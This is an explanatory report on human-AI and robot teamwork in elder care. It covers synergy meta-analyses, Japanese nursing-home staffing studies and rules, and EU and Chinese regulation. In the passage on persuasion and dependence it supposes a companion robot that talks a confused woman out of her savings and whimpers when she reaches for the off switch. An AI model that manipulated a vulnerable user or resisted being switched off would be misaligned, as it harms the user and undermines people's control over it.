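The average combines very different results, with synergy at 0.46 where people were better than the AI and −0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer, which would explain why the same set-up worked for birds but failed for hotel reviews. Part of the reason may simply be that when the AI is better, people have more of its correct answers to wrongly overrule.

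Results also depended on the task. When people chose between fixed options, as with alerts, synergy was −0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it was 0.19. The second figure could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was probably real. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the job between the person and the AI in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, but with so few experiments the true figure could lie anywhere from −0.42 to 0.87.

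All of that evidence predates today's AI. In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only *generative AI*, systems such as chatbots that produce text or images. Augmentation was 0.53, based on 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Synergy was −0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18), based on only 171 effects from 54 experiments. Researchers had measured the AI alone for fewer than one effect in eleven, so most of this literature can't show whether the person added anything.

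The 2026 synergy figure is lower than the 2024 one, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is not good evidence that teams are getting worse. The 2026 figure also depends somewhat on outliers. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight of them, the loss shrank to −0.20. For augmentation, smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits, possibly because small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

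#### How much the results vary

Individual results varied widely. Researchers measure this *heterogeneity* with I², the share of the variation between results that sampling chance can't explain. In the update, it was 92.9% for augmentation and 93.8% for synergy, so nearly all the variation reflects real differences between people, tasks, systems and methods. An average of −0.35 is a reason to test Joan's aide and her robot together instead of assuming that they will outperform the better of them alone, but it doesn't mean that they will do worse.

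Experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better on both augmentation and synergy. This supports the effort put into function allocation, but the evidence is weak. The difference in synergy had a p-value of 0.031, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least as large about 3% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons, so a few such results are likely to be flukes. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways. The team's earlier analysis, from 2024, found no significant effect of division of labour. The update also found that people gained more from AIs that explained their answers, which the earlier analysis did not find.

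#### Can an automated review be trusted?

AI agents did nearly all the work for the update. They screened 15,495 records by title and abstract, read the 2,403 papers that remained, kept 420 and extracted the numbers from those. The system will repeat the search on a schedule, so its results can keep up with the field, unlike those of a review that takes people a year or more.

An error at one stage carries through to the next, and anyone is unlikely to notice a paper that the agents wrongly reject. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. They also had another company's model recheck samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. But finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about one paper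 in ten, and models from different companies may make the same mistakes. The main result is more believable because it matches the 2024 analysis, which people did by hand on almost entirely different studies.

### Where the gains come from

If the carer and the robot made all the same mistakes, neither could correct the other. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) trace useful differences to two sources in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*. With *information asymmetry*, one side knows something the other doesn't. Joan's robot may have recorded that she got up five times in the night, while her aide may know that a visitor kept her up late. With *capability asymmetry*, both have the same information but process it differently. The robot might detect a slow change in Joan's walking speed over three months, while the aide might understand at once why Joan has stopped using the back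 door.

Hemmer and colleagues tested each source of complementarity in a separate experiment. In one, people and an AI estimated house prices from the same table of data, but only the people could also see a photograph of the house. In the other, people classified images with AIs whose abilities differed from theirs to varying degrees. Differences in information and ability increased both the possible gain from teamwork and the gain teams achieved, and the teams outperformed both people and AI working alone.

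They also separate the *potential* for complementarity from the *effect*, the part of that potential a team achieves. In the alert example, the carer would gain 10 alerts over the robot if she always picked the right answer when they disagreed. She actually gains 4. The 5 alerts that both misjudge are a further potential gain, but only if they can work out an answer that neither had at the start. Low potential and a poor effect need different remedies. If the robot already knows everything the carer knows, training her to use its advice won't help much, and she would do better to visit Joan and find out something new.

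Accuracy alone doesn't measure this potential. Suppose the carer still gets 80 alerts right and the robot 85, but they now share 12 errors instead of 5. Only three alerts remain that the carer alone gets right, so the largest possible synergy falls from 10 to 3. The *correlation* between their errors, meaning their tendency to go wrong on the same alerts, rises from 0.14 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together.

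#### Limits on what teams can achieve

Several recent papers try to calculate when synergy is impossible. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) study rules that combine two team members' answers using only how confident each member is. They argue that no such rule can beat the better member once the members' errors are correlated above some threshold, because when the two disagree, both are mostly guessing. In their data on people and AIs classifying images, pairs below the threshold gained 4.2% on average, while those above it gained 0.3%, which could be chance.

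The general idea is convincing, but a care home shouldn't use their formula to approve a robot. They note that the formula is exact only when both sides are barely better than guessing. If both are right 80% of the time, it gives a threshold of 3.2 for a correlation, which can't exceed 1. Their limit also doesn't apply to people who reach a new answer by talking a problem through, or to an aide who goes to look.

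*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that synergy may be possible only within a range of machine ability. When people misuse advice, a weak AI makes their decisions worse on balance, and a very strong one performs better alone. This range narrows as the information held by the person and the AI overlaps more. A robot could therefore pass a test of synergy and then fail it after an upgrade, even though the upgrade gives Joan better alerts.

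It is also hard to make a machine err differently from people. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that current models don't naturally meet the conditions for synergy on a range of forecasting tests, and that instructing them in ways meant to make their errors differ from people's had limited success. However, *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) proves that a team can gain even if both sides do worse on the same kind of case, provided that their relative strengths differ enough from one kind to another. For example, night-time alerts may be hard for both the carer and the robot, but the carer may be much better than the robot at alerts involving confusion.

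It also helps if the machine's confidence indicates whether it is right. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) asked 110 people to judge which colour of dot was most common in a short animation, with advice from an AI that stated its confidence. People did better when the AI was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, and a less accurate AI could help them more than a more accurate one if its confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. For Joan's carer, a robot that is right 82% of the time and usually reports low confidence when it is wrong may be more useful than one that is right 85% of the time and always reports high confidence. This advantage disappears if the carer is only guessing, since she should then follow the more accurate robot every time.

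#### A team that did better

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found synergy in a task with repeated decisions. In a classroom experiment, 69 people played a game about ordering the right amount of stock. A language model combined with a standard ordering formula scored 0.482 on a profit scale without human input. People who used only the formula's advice scored 0.466, and people who saw the model's recommendation and reasoning before placing each order scored 0.534. The people working with the model added most when it had missed something, such as an order that never arrived.

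In another version, the model placed the orders and people could give it general guidance every four rounds. The score was 0.464, no better than when the model worked alone. This is a concern for supervised autonomy, because occasional guidance from a distance is probably all a busy relative can offer a robot. But ordering stock in a game is very different from helping someone at home. The experiment also didn't measure people working entirely alone, since even those without the language model had help from the formula.

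Baek and colleagues also estimated how many individuals gained. An average can rise because weak players copy the AI and strong ones ignore it, even if nobody does better than they or the AI could have alone. No player tried the same scenario both with and without the AI, so the researchers couldn't identify who benefited. By comparing the spread of scores, they calculated that at least 30% to 60% of players did, depending on the scenario.

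### What carries over to care

The experiments in the meta-analyses mostly involve decisions and text. The 2026 update also excludes "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a hidden person plays the AI, and studies that measured only how people felt about working with it. Both kinds of study are common in social robotics. The average of −0.35 is therefore a poor predictor of results with a robot that moves around a home.

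The method carries over better than the numbers do, at least for judgments such as whether an alert is real. A care home can get all three arms from the same stream of alerts. For a trial period, the robot records its answer without acting on it or showing it to anyone, and the carer handles every alert as usual. This gives a separate score for each. The carer then starts seeing the robot's answers, which gives a score for the two together. The home doesn't have to leave residents alone with a robot to find out how well it performs.

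The method doesn't work for a conversation or a bath, because the robot can't act in secret and there may be no correct answer. If Joan refuses a walk, nobody can check afterwards whether she was right.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give further reasons not to treat synergy as the only standard, even for judgments with a right answer. A team achieves synergy by outperforming both the person and the machine working alone, so if both are poor, the team can achieve it and still perform poorly. An average can also hide worse results for one group. A care home's overall score might improve while alerts about residents with dementia get less accurate, so the home should report the accuracy of those alerts separately.

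Accuracy also gives all errors the same weight. Suppose the team that scores 89 dismisses five real falls among its 11 errors, while the robot alone dismisses only one among its 15. The team shows synergy in accuracy but is clearly less safe, because a false alarm usually leads only to a phone call, while a missed fall can leave someone on the floor overnight.

Ferrario and colleagues also want researchers to count the time and other resources a gain takes. If the carer spends two minutes on each of the 100 alerts, she works for 200 minutes to get four more right than the robot would have alone, or 50 minutes for each extra correct decision. That time may be well spent if those four are falls, but if they are false alarms, Joan would probably rather have the carer's company. The carer could save much of this time by checking only the kinds of alert on which she often corrects the robot.

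### A set of measures for care

A care service needs several measures, because a robot can improve one part of Joan's life and worsen another. Five measures would cover most of what people have wanted from these machines or feared about them.

| Measure | What to record | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Falls, missed or doubled doses, missed emergencies, time until help arrives | Serious events are rare, so a few quiet months prove little |
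| Wellbeing | Her own account of her mood, comfort and loneliness; if she can't give one, observations by someone who knows her well | She may give polite answers, especially to the robot or to staff |
| Human contact | Time with other people, and whether she wanted and enjoyed it | A rushed visit counts for as many minutes as a good one |
| Carer workload | All working time, including relatives' unpaid time, broken nights and strain | An agency's records leave out what the family does |
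| The user's say | Whether people and the robot respect her refusals, whether she can change settings, whether she would keep the arrangement | Few refusals may mean that she is content or that she has given up |

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, is at most a measure of workload, because a carer can keep 20 robots running while the residents are miserable.

Looking for synergy on each of these measures separately would miss one of the best reasons to combine a person and a robot. Suppose a care agency compares three arrangements for Joan, with these invented results. The robot-alone column is an estimate, because it would be wrong to leave her with only a robot in order to measure it.

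| | Aide alone | Robot alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed doses per month | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Hours of company per week | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Together, the robot and the aide are no better than the robot alone at preventing missed doses and no better than the aide alone at providing company, so synergy is zero on both measures. Joan is still better off with both, because neither alone gives her both reliable medicine and a person to talk to. This is complementarity across outcomes, which a single accuracy score can't measure.

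The agency shouldn't add the five measures into one total either. If it did, ten fewer missed doses could cancel out the loss of a weekly visit, and whoever chose the weights would decide the result. It would be better to set limits beforehand, for instance that serious incidents don't increase, that Joan doesn't lose time with people unless she wants to, and that her son doesn't take on more night calls. An arrangement that stays within those limits and improves at least one measure is worth keeping.

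Some results will still conflict. The robot might reduce missed doses but irritate Joan with its reminders. Joan can judge how much irritation she would accept for fewer missed doses, which no formula can determine, if somebody asks her before the trial and again after she has lived with the robot for a month.

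## What happens to care when robots join the staff?

Joan would learn only about her own care from a month with a robot. Most of the broader evidence comes from Japan, where the government has helped nursing homes buy robots since 2015 and now lets some facilities that use technology run with fewer staff. Few of these machines talk. The most common are sensors that alert a carer when a resident gets out of bed, followed by devices that help staff lift people.

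### More robots, more carers

For *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston surveyed Japanese homes in early 2020 and again in 2022 about their robots, staff and quality of care. Homes with more robots tended to have slightly more carers. According to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, a 10% increase in robots went with about 0.3% more carers. The link was strongest for monitoring robots, of which the average home had 7.7 in 2020. Doubling that number went with 3% more care staff, or about 1.2 people.

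Staff left less often as homes adopted more robots. Homes also used restraints less and their residents had fewer bed sores, especially in homes with monitoring robots. Residents fell more often in homes with robots that help them move around, perhaps because frail people tried to do more.

Lee and colleagues describe a shift in carers' effort towards "human touch" tasks, which would mean that residents received some of the time saved. This is encouraging, but it rests on homes' survey answers, and nobody timed how long carers spent with residents. Monitoring and lifting robots were also associated with more residents, so 3% more carers may not have meant more carers per resident.

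It's also unclear how much of this the robots caused. Good management may lead a home to buy sensors, keep its staff and prevent bed sores. ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024) reports that productivity and revenue rose by 2% after homes adopted robots, but this is a correlation. Lee and colleagues acknowledge funding from Stanford and Notre Dame universities and a Japanese public research programme, but none from a robot maker.

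### Using subsidies to look for causes

In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of robots from the effect of good management. They used a 2017 survey of 857 nursing homes, 26% of which had a robot. About 15% had monitoring robots, and under 3% had robots for communication or comfort. Homes with robots were more likely to have a human resources manager and to be trying to raise wages to keep staff, so simply comparing them with other homes would be misleading.

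The researchers therefore used an *instrumental variable*, something that affects whether a home has robots but should have no other connection with its staffing. Theirs was the number of robots per nursing home that each prefecture (one of Japan's 47 regions) planned to subsidise. The subsidy typically covered half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen, or about $1,000. Homes didn't set their prefecture's policy, so if homes in generous prefectures had more staff, robots could be the reason. A simplified version of the calculation is:

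effect of a robot = difference in staffing ÷ difference in the share of homes with robots

Suppose 30% of homes in generous prefectures have robots, compared with 20% elsewhere, and homes in generous prefectures have 2.8% more carers on average. If the additional robots explain the whole staffing gap, adopting robots must raise a home's staffing by 28% (2.8% ÷ 0.10).

Those inputs are invented, but 28% was the study's actual estimate for care workers. The estimate was 39% for nurses and about 26% for all staff. A plain comparison put the difference at only 3 to 8%. The entire increase was among non-regular staff, who often work part-time and have fewer benefits. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled, from an average of about 12.

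The division also magnifies errors. If generous prefectures in the example had 1% more carers for some unrelated reason, the estimate would be 10 points too high. Eggleston and colleagues found no significant differences between prefectures with and without subsidies, and they allowed for other subsidies meant to help homes recruit. But with only 47 prefectures, such checks can easily miss something. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, which is hard to believe. The average home had 42 care workers, so a discount of up to $1,000 per robot would eventually have to lead to about 12 more.

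The survey also didn't record hours, so more staff doesn't necessarily mean more care. A home that replaced 12 non-regular workers on 30 hours a week with 24 on 15 hours would double its non-regular workforce without giving residents any more staff time.

Managers of homes with robots were less likely to consider staff retention a problem. In a separate survey in January 2020, 72% of more than 700 managers agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress, and 86% agreed that wearable lifting aids reduce physical strain. Their staff might have answered differently. In an earlier version of the paper, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka also reported that robots lowered regular nurses' monthly wages. The researchers considered this consistent with a lighter burden, though the nurses may have seen it as a pay cut.

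The work had funding from Stanford and the same Japanese research programme. In August 2026, Shorenstein APARC, a Stanford research centre, reported its publication in an announcement titled *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*. The title's claim about care quality goes further than the main results, which concern staffing, retention and revenue rather than residents' health.

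### Three robots that went back

The ethnographer James Wright studied one care home for seven months and came away with a much less favourable picture. In *Relatives and Robots*, a conversation published by the anthropology association AAGE, Wright explains that the aim was to see how staff worked before three robots arrived, while they were there and after they left. The robots were Hug, a lifting machine; Paro, the robotic seal; and Pepper, which helped with recreation.

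The staff had good reason to want help. A resident who couldn't stand needed lifting eight times a day, and 86% of the staff complained of back pain. But the home's director eventually decided that none of the robots had saved enough work, and the home returned them.

Wright, quoted in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*, writes, "The care robots themselves required care". Staff had to move them, clean them, start them up, explain them to residents repeatedly, watch them in use and put them away. Suppose that fetching and returning a lifting robot adds two minutes to each lift. For a resident who needs eight lifts a day, that's 16 extra minutes. The robot might still be worth using to protect the carer's back, even though it would take more time.

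In Wright's account, the robots also interfered with the parts of the job that staff found most meaningful. Residents may have had a different view. Wright's descriptions of them suggest that Paro may have done more for residents than staff recognised, and a director trying to save labour could overlook that.

Other homes seem to have had similar trouble. Wright (MIT Technology Review, 2023) cites a survey of more than 9,000 Japanese elder-care institutions in which only about 10% had introduced any care robot by 2019. There is also some evidence that homes often use robots briefly and then lock them in a cupboard. Eggleston and colleagues, citing a 2024 review by Trainum and others, report that few studies have found that technology consistently reduces support staff's workload.

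Wright's findings and the national surveys can both be right. The surveys found the clearest benefits from monitoring robots, and the home Wright studied tried none. Someone has to bring Pepper in and run the session, whereas a bed sensor stays in place and doesn't have to be introduced to residents. The surveys may also overstate the benefits of robots, because a home that tried one and sent it back would probably be counted as a home without robots.

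Ethnographic fieldwork in a hospital laboratory found that robots depend on staff there too. The work robots did for people relied on work people did for the robots, and this became more complicated when several robots and several people worked together. The same could happen in a care home that combines bed sensors, headsets and record-keeping software. An alert from the sensor helps a resident only if a carer is wearing a charged headset, and the quality of the record depends on what somebody enters afterwards.

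### Fewer staff for the same residents

Japan normally requires care facilities to have the equivalent of one full-time nurse or care worker for every three residents who need care. Since 2024, some facilities that use technology have needed only 0.9 for every three residents. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2025) describes this exception in *特定施設等における人員配置基準の特例的な柔軟化等について*, slides for a government working group. The exception applies to private care homes and certain other housing for older people, not to the non-profit nursing homes in Eggleston and colleagues' study.

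For 90 residents, the minimum falls from 30 full-time workers to 27. Because these workers must also cover nights and weekends, 30 of them working 40 hours a week provide an average of 7.1 people on duty at any moment, and 27 provide 6.4, before allowing for holidays and illness.

SOMPO Care, a company that runs care homes, proposed the idea to a regulatory reform group in December 2021, according to Japan's Cabinet Office (2023) in *高齢者施設における人員配置基準の特例的な柔軟化に関する検討状況*. An operator can save on wages if it needs fewer staff, so the conditions attached to the rule matter a great deal.

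Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2024) sent local authorities a notice on staffing standards for care facilities that take advanced steps to improve productivity, *「指定居宅サービス等の事業の人員、設備及び運営に関する基準」等における生産性向上に先進的に取り組む特定施設等に係る人員配置基準の留意点について*. Such a facility must put a sensor in every room that alerts staff when a resident is getting out of bed. Residents or their families must consent, and they can ask staff to turn the sensor off. All care workers on a shift must use headsets or a similar way of contacting one another, and the facility must have software for care records. It must also reorganise the work, for example by having assistants clean rooms and clear up after meals.

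The facility then has to try the new arrangement for at least three months. During this trial it keeps its normal number of staff, but some of them wait in the building without working. Afterwards it must show four things:

- Care workers spend a larger share of their time on direct care.
- Residents' wellbeing and their everyday and cognitive functioning have not got worse.
- Average working hours and overtime have fallen.
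- Care workers' stress and motivation have not got worse.

If it passes, it can reduce its staff, but only to the level it tested. It must repeat the checks every year and have people on call who can arrive within about 30 minutes in an emergency.

This is a much better procedure than buying sensors and cutting shifts straight away. The standby staff let a facility discover a problem while it still has people to deal with it, and the checks include residents' wellbeing. But the first check is flawed because it measures the share of carers' time spent on direct care rather than the amount.

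direct care = total working time × share spent on direct care

Suppose carers work 1,000 hours a week and spend 43% of them on direct care, which gives residents 430 hours. If total hours then fall to 900 and the share rises to 46%, the facility passes the first check, but residents get only 414 hours. The share would have to reach 47.8% to keep direct care at 430 hours.

### What the trials behind the rule found

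Before adopting the rule, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare ran trials lasting about two to five months in 17 homes belonging to four operators. It gives the results in *特定施設（介護付き有料老人ホーム）等における人員配置基準の特例的な柔軟化*. One operator ran 12 of the homes and introduced sensors, headsets, bathing equipment and devices that turn people over in bed. Some care workers also stopped giving care and concentrated on chores such as cleaning and preparing meals.

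| Twelve homes, one operator | Before | During the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Residents per care worker | 2.49 | 2.88 |
| Share of carers' daytime spent on direct care | 43% | 49% |
| Share of carers' daytime spent on chores | 26% | 17% |
| Share of carers' night-time spent on direct care | 34% | 30% |
| Daytime work done by carers (all daytime work before = 100) | 98 | 76 |
| Daytime work done by the workers moved to chores | 0 | 17 |

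The ministry emphasises that carers' daytime work fell to 76% of the original total. But of that 24-point drop, 17 points moved to colleagues and 1 point to assistants, so everyone's combined daytime work fell by only about 6%.

Residents can get less direct care even when its share rises, as it did in the trial by six percentage points. Before the trial, direct care took up 43 of every 69 minutes that carers spent on care and chores combined, or about 61 of their 98 points of daytime work. During the trial, it took up 49 of every 66 minutes, or about 56 of their 76 points. By this estimate, total daytime direct care fell by about 8%.

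Residents may have lost less than 8% of their company. With the new bathing equipment, one carer could give a bath that had taken two, so the total time carers spent with residents fell without leaving the resident alone. The estimate also leaves out the walks and conversations that carers fitted into their spare time. At night, less contact may even have helped. Staff reported that residents slept better because devices turned them in bed and carers came into their rooms less often.

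The time saved helped residents more directly in some homes than in others. At the 12 homes, carers used some of it to take residents for walks, talk with them and help tidy their rooms. A second operator also reported more time with residents. At a third, staff mainly used the time to plan activities and hold meetings about the new way of working, which may eventually help residents but isn't time with them. Operators stood to gain too, because the increase from 2.49 to 2.88 residents per worker means about 14% fewer working staff for the same number of residents. Under the new rule, a home near the legal minimum could use some of that reduction to cut wage costs.

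The trials are weaker evidence for the rule than they first appear. Only six of the 17 homes ended with more than three residents per worker, so the other 11 never went below the old staffing minimum. The highest ratio was 3.30, so no home tested the new limit of 3.33. There were no comparison homes, and having extra staff on standby may have made everyone feel safer. The ministry itself found no significant correlation between the technology a home had introduced and the staffing level it reached.

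*Nursing Home Staffing and Quality*, based on surveys of more than 1,000 Japanese homes in 2020, 2022 and 2024, adds a reason for caution, since homes with more staff per resident reported fewer pressure ulcers (bed sores), though they didn't use restraints any less. In Lee and colleagues' surveys, monitoring robots were also associated with fewer bed sores, so sensors might make up for missing staff, but neither study tested this directly. Bed sores aren't among the four things a facility has to compare before it cuts staff, but they would be easy to add because care workers see residents' skin at every wash.

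### Companion robots outside the nursing home

In a private home there may be no staff to start a robot or explain it, so relatives, volunteers or researchers have to do it. In the *Co-STAR* trial, for instance, relatives often had to help start the therapy sessions.

Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues (2026), in *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare*, reviewed 39 studies of social robots used in real homes. Most of the studies involved older people and expensive, humanlike robots, which designers had rarely developed with their users. The reviewers looked for what helps or hinders use, not for an average effect on loneliness or health. They grouped the reasons under the robot, the user, the setting and the interaction between user and robot. Some reasons were very ordinary, as in one study where two people lost interest in Paro because, according to relatives,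 they preferred to play with their dogs.

The reviewers found weaknesses that could make robots seem more successful than they are. Some studies recruited only older people who were already comfortable with technology. In four randomised trials, it was unclear whether assessors knew who had received a robot. This matters most for outcomes such as mood, because an assessor who hopes the robot works may notice a smile that another would miss. Two of these trials also did not adequately explain how they assigned people to groups.

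It is difficult to separate the effect of a companion robot from that of the person who brings it. In the English scheme with AI personas, which are not robots, Galvez Trigo and Willis report that volunteers from the visiting service help older people learn to use the app. If those people feel less lonely, the volunteers may be the reason. West Berkshire Council has been trying robotic pets in its care homes, where the same problem arises if staff hand a resident a robotic cat and stay to chat. A fair test would compare residents given the robot with residents given an ordinary soft toy, brought by the same staff for the same length of time, and with residents who receive their usual care. That would help to separate the robot's effect from that of the toy and the visit.

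For ElliQ, the talking tabletop device, a comparison would also need to include the number of calls and visits, because a user who enjoys it may call her sister less or have more to tell her. The University of Texas study has not yet shown which happens.

### The comparison care homes need

Neither the Japanese studies nor the hospital laboratory fieldwork tested robots without staff, so they couldn't measure synergy. They could compare staff who had robots with staff who didn't, or the same staff before and after the robots arrived. Such studies can at best show augmentation, and only if the comparison is fair. That is enough for a care home, because a home with 90 residents and bed sensors would still need carers.

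In the ministry's trials, homes installed equipment and reorganised their work at the same time, so the results can't show which of the two helped. It would be more useful to add a group of homes that only reorganised their work. One home saved a minute or two per resident by buying a more powerful hairdryer. Moving chores to separate workers, which a home can do without sensors, accounted for much of the fall in carers' daytime work at the 12 homes.

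The ministry could therefore compare three groups of homes: one that carries on as usual, one that only reorganises the work, and one that reorganises it and adds the technology. It should record the minutes each resident spends with a carer, since these can fall even when carers spend a larger share of their day with residents. If the second group did as well as the third, homes could spend the sensor money on another carer.

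## What do laws and standards require?

Japan's staffing rule sets how many carers must be in a building. Most other laws that affect care robots regulate the machine and the company behind it. As of October 2026, the main European, Chinese and American rules don't require anyone to watch any of these three products while it runs in a private home: a talking companion on Joan's kitchen table, a robot that lifts her or fetches things, and a soft toy that uses a language model to chat with a seven-year-old. The rules do require some makers to provide a way to stop the machine, a person to contact in a crisis or a warning that the user is talking to an AI.

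### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed rule on oversight. Under Article 14, the maker of a *high-risk* AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely with a button or something similar. The maker must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the Act's term for overtrust.

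This covers causal power and epistemic access, two of the four conditions Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. A maker can do much less about the other two, because good design won't keep a night nurse alert or give her the right motives. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But neither article limits how many robots one person may oversee, or requires anyone to test whether that person notices faults. A care home could therefore appoint an overseer mainly for show, which is the danger Green sees in such rules.

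The duty to appoint an overseer also doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A care home that puts a high-risk robot in Joan's room must choose somebody suitable to oversee it, but her son has no such duty if he buys the same robot for her flat. The exemption is reasonable, because it would be hard to make every family complete training before using a robot. But it means users have the fewest legal duties in private homes, where a robot is most likely to be alone with somebody.

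### Which robots are high-risk?

No robot has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new date for a robot depends on why its AI counts as high-risk.

The EU AI Act treats some AI systems as high-risk because of what people use them for. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists recruitment, credit scoring and emotion recognition as examples, and the rules for these uses apply from 2 December 2027. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A companion robot that judges its user's mood from their expression would therefore be high-risk. One that responds only to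 the user's words probably wouldn't be, even if it were just as persuasive.

Other AI systems are high-risk if they are products covered by certain EU safety laws, or safety components of such products, and the relevant law requires an outside body to check the product. The high-risk rules apply to these systems from 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus narrowed this category. AI used only for convenience, user assistance or better performance no longer counts as a safety component, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that AI whose failure would endanger health or safety still does. A product also doesn't become high-risk if it needs an outside check only because of radio interference, so a companion robot won't fall under Article 14 just because it has Wi-Fi.

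| Product | When EU oversight requirements are due | What is likely to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Talking companion | 2 December 2027, if it reads emotions from a face or voice | A companion that responds only to words |
| Robot that lifts or fetches | 2 August 2028, if its AI affects safety and an outside body must check it | A robot whose AI has no effect on safety, or whose maker may certify it |
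| AI toy | 2 August 2028 on the same conditions; 2 December 2027 if it reads emotions | Most toys whose AI only talks |

Older models get a further exemption. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk robot before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. An emotion-reading companion launched in November 2027 could still be on sale in 2032 without Article 14 oversight. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the model is older, so a resident of a council-run care home may get protection before someone with the same robot at home.

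### Robots that lift and fetch

Robots that lift people can injure them. The Omnibus moved most of the regulation of these robots from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation of 2023. Joan's lifting robot may come under that regulation, under medical device law or partly under both.

*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must add the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that, in principle, manufacturers will no longer need separate assessments for the AI in a safety component and for the whole machine. This should save work without lowering the standard for the machine.

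One duty may still be lost in the move. The Commission has to carry over the section that contains Article 14, along with the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. It doesn't have to carry over Article 26, which requires a care home to assign a competent overseer. A lifting robot regulated as machinery will therefore have to allow human oversight, but the AI Act won't require the home to assign anyone to oversee it. Workplace safety law or care home rules may still require staff training.

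The Machinery Regulation is due to replace the machinery directive in January 2027. It requires most machines to have an emergency stop. Where relevant, a machine that moves around autonomously must let a supervisor receive information from a distance and stop it, restart it or send it to a safe position. Makers must also consider the psychological stress of sharing a space with the machine.

An emergency stop needs careful design when a robot is lifting a person. If the robot cuts power to its arms while Joan is in the air, she falls, and if it freezes, she may hang there until somebody arrives. A safe stop would probably hold her steady and then lower her slowly, even if the power fails.

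Medical device law applies when the maker intends a product for a medical purpose, which includes compensating for a disability. A machine sold for lifting disabled people will usually qualify, but a humanoid sold for housework won't. Joan's son could still use NEO to help her out of a chair, although its maker hasn't had to prove that it can lift people safely. Article 14 of the AI Act may not apply even to a medical device, because it covers only high-risk systems. Makers can certify simple patient hoists themselves, and a lifting robot in the same low-risk class wouldn't count as high-risk under the Act.

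Engineers also have a voluntary standard for such machines, ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition, which ISO has been revising, covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. It requires makers to provide ways to stop the robot and to ensure that its wrong decisions don't create an unacceptable risk. The standard treats mental stress as a hazard, but it is mostly about physical injury and doesn't deal with a lonely person's growing dependence on a machine. It excludes medical devices and toys, so makers of AI toys need a different standard, and makers of lifting robots may need one too.

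China is developing standards for physical robots too. In their commentary *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, lawyers at the firm Han Kun (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describe a national system of standards for humanoids and other AI with a body. They link it to physical safety measures such as collision protection and emergency stops. They also note that Chinese law has not yet settled who is liable when a robot's own decision causes harm, or how people and machines should share decisions in care.

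### Persuasion and dependence

Emergency stops do little to protect a user from a companion robot that harms her through what it says. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploits people's vulnerability because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the AI materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

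A companion robot that talked a confused woman into giving away her savings would probably break this rule, whether or not it counted as high-risk. A robot that whimpers when she reaches for the off switch is harder to judge, because a single whimper does little harm. A lawyer would have to show that months of whimpering had seriously harmed her, for example by driving away her friends.

Makers must also ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since August 2026 because the Omnibus did not change the AI Act's general start date, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms.

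The Act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. So a care home could break the law by using a resident's robot to assess whether her aide was cheerful enough.

#### China's rules on emotional AI

China regulates dependence more directly. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), in force since 15 July, apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Providers may not aim to replace users' social lives or make users dependent. They must remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user seems to be becoming dependent, they must also show a prominent notice that the conversation is with an AI.

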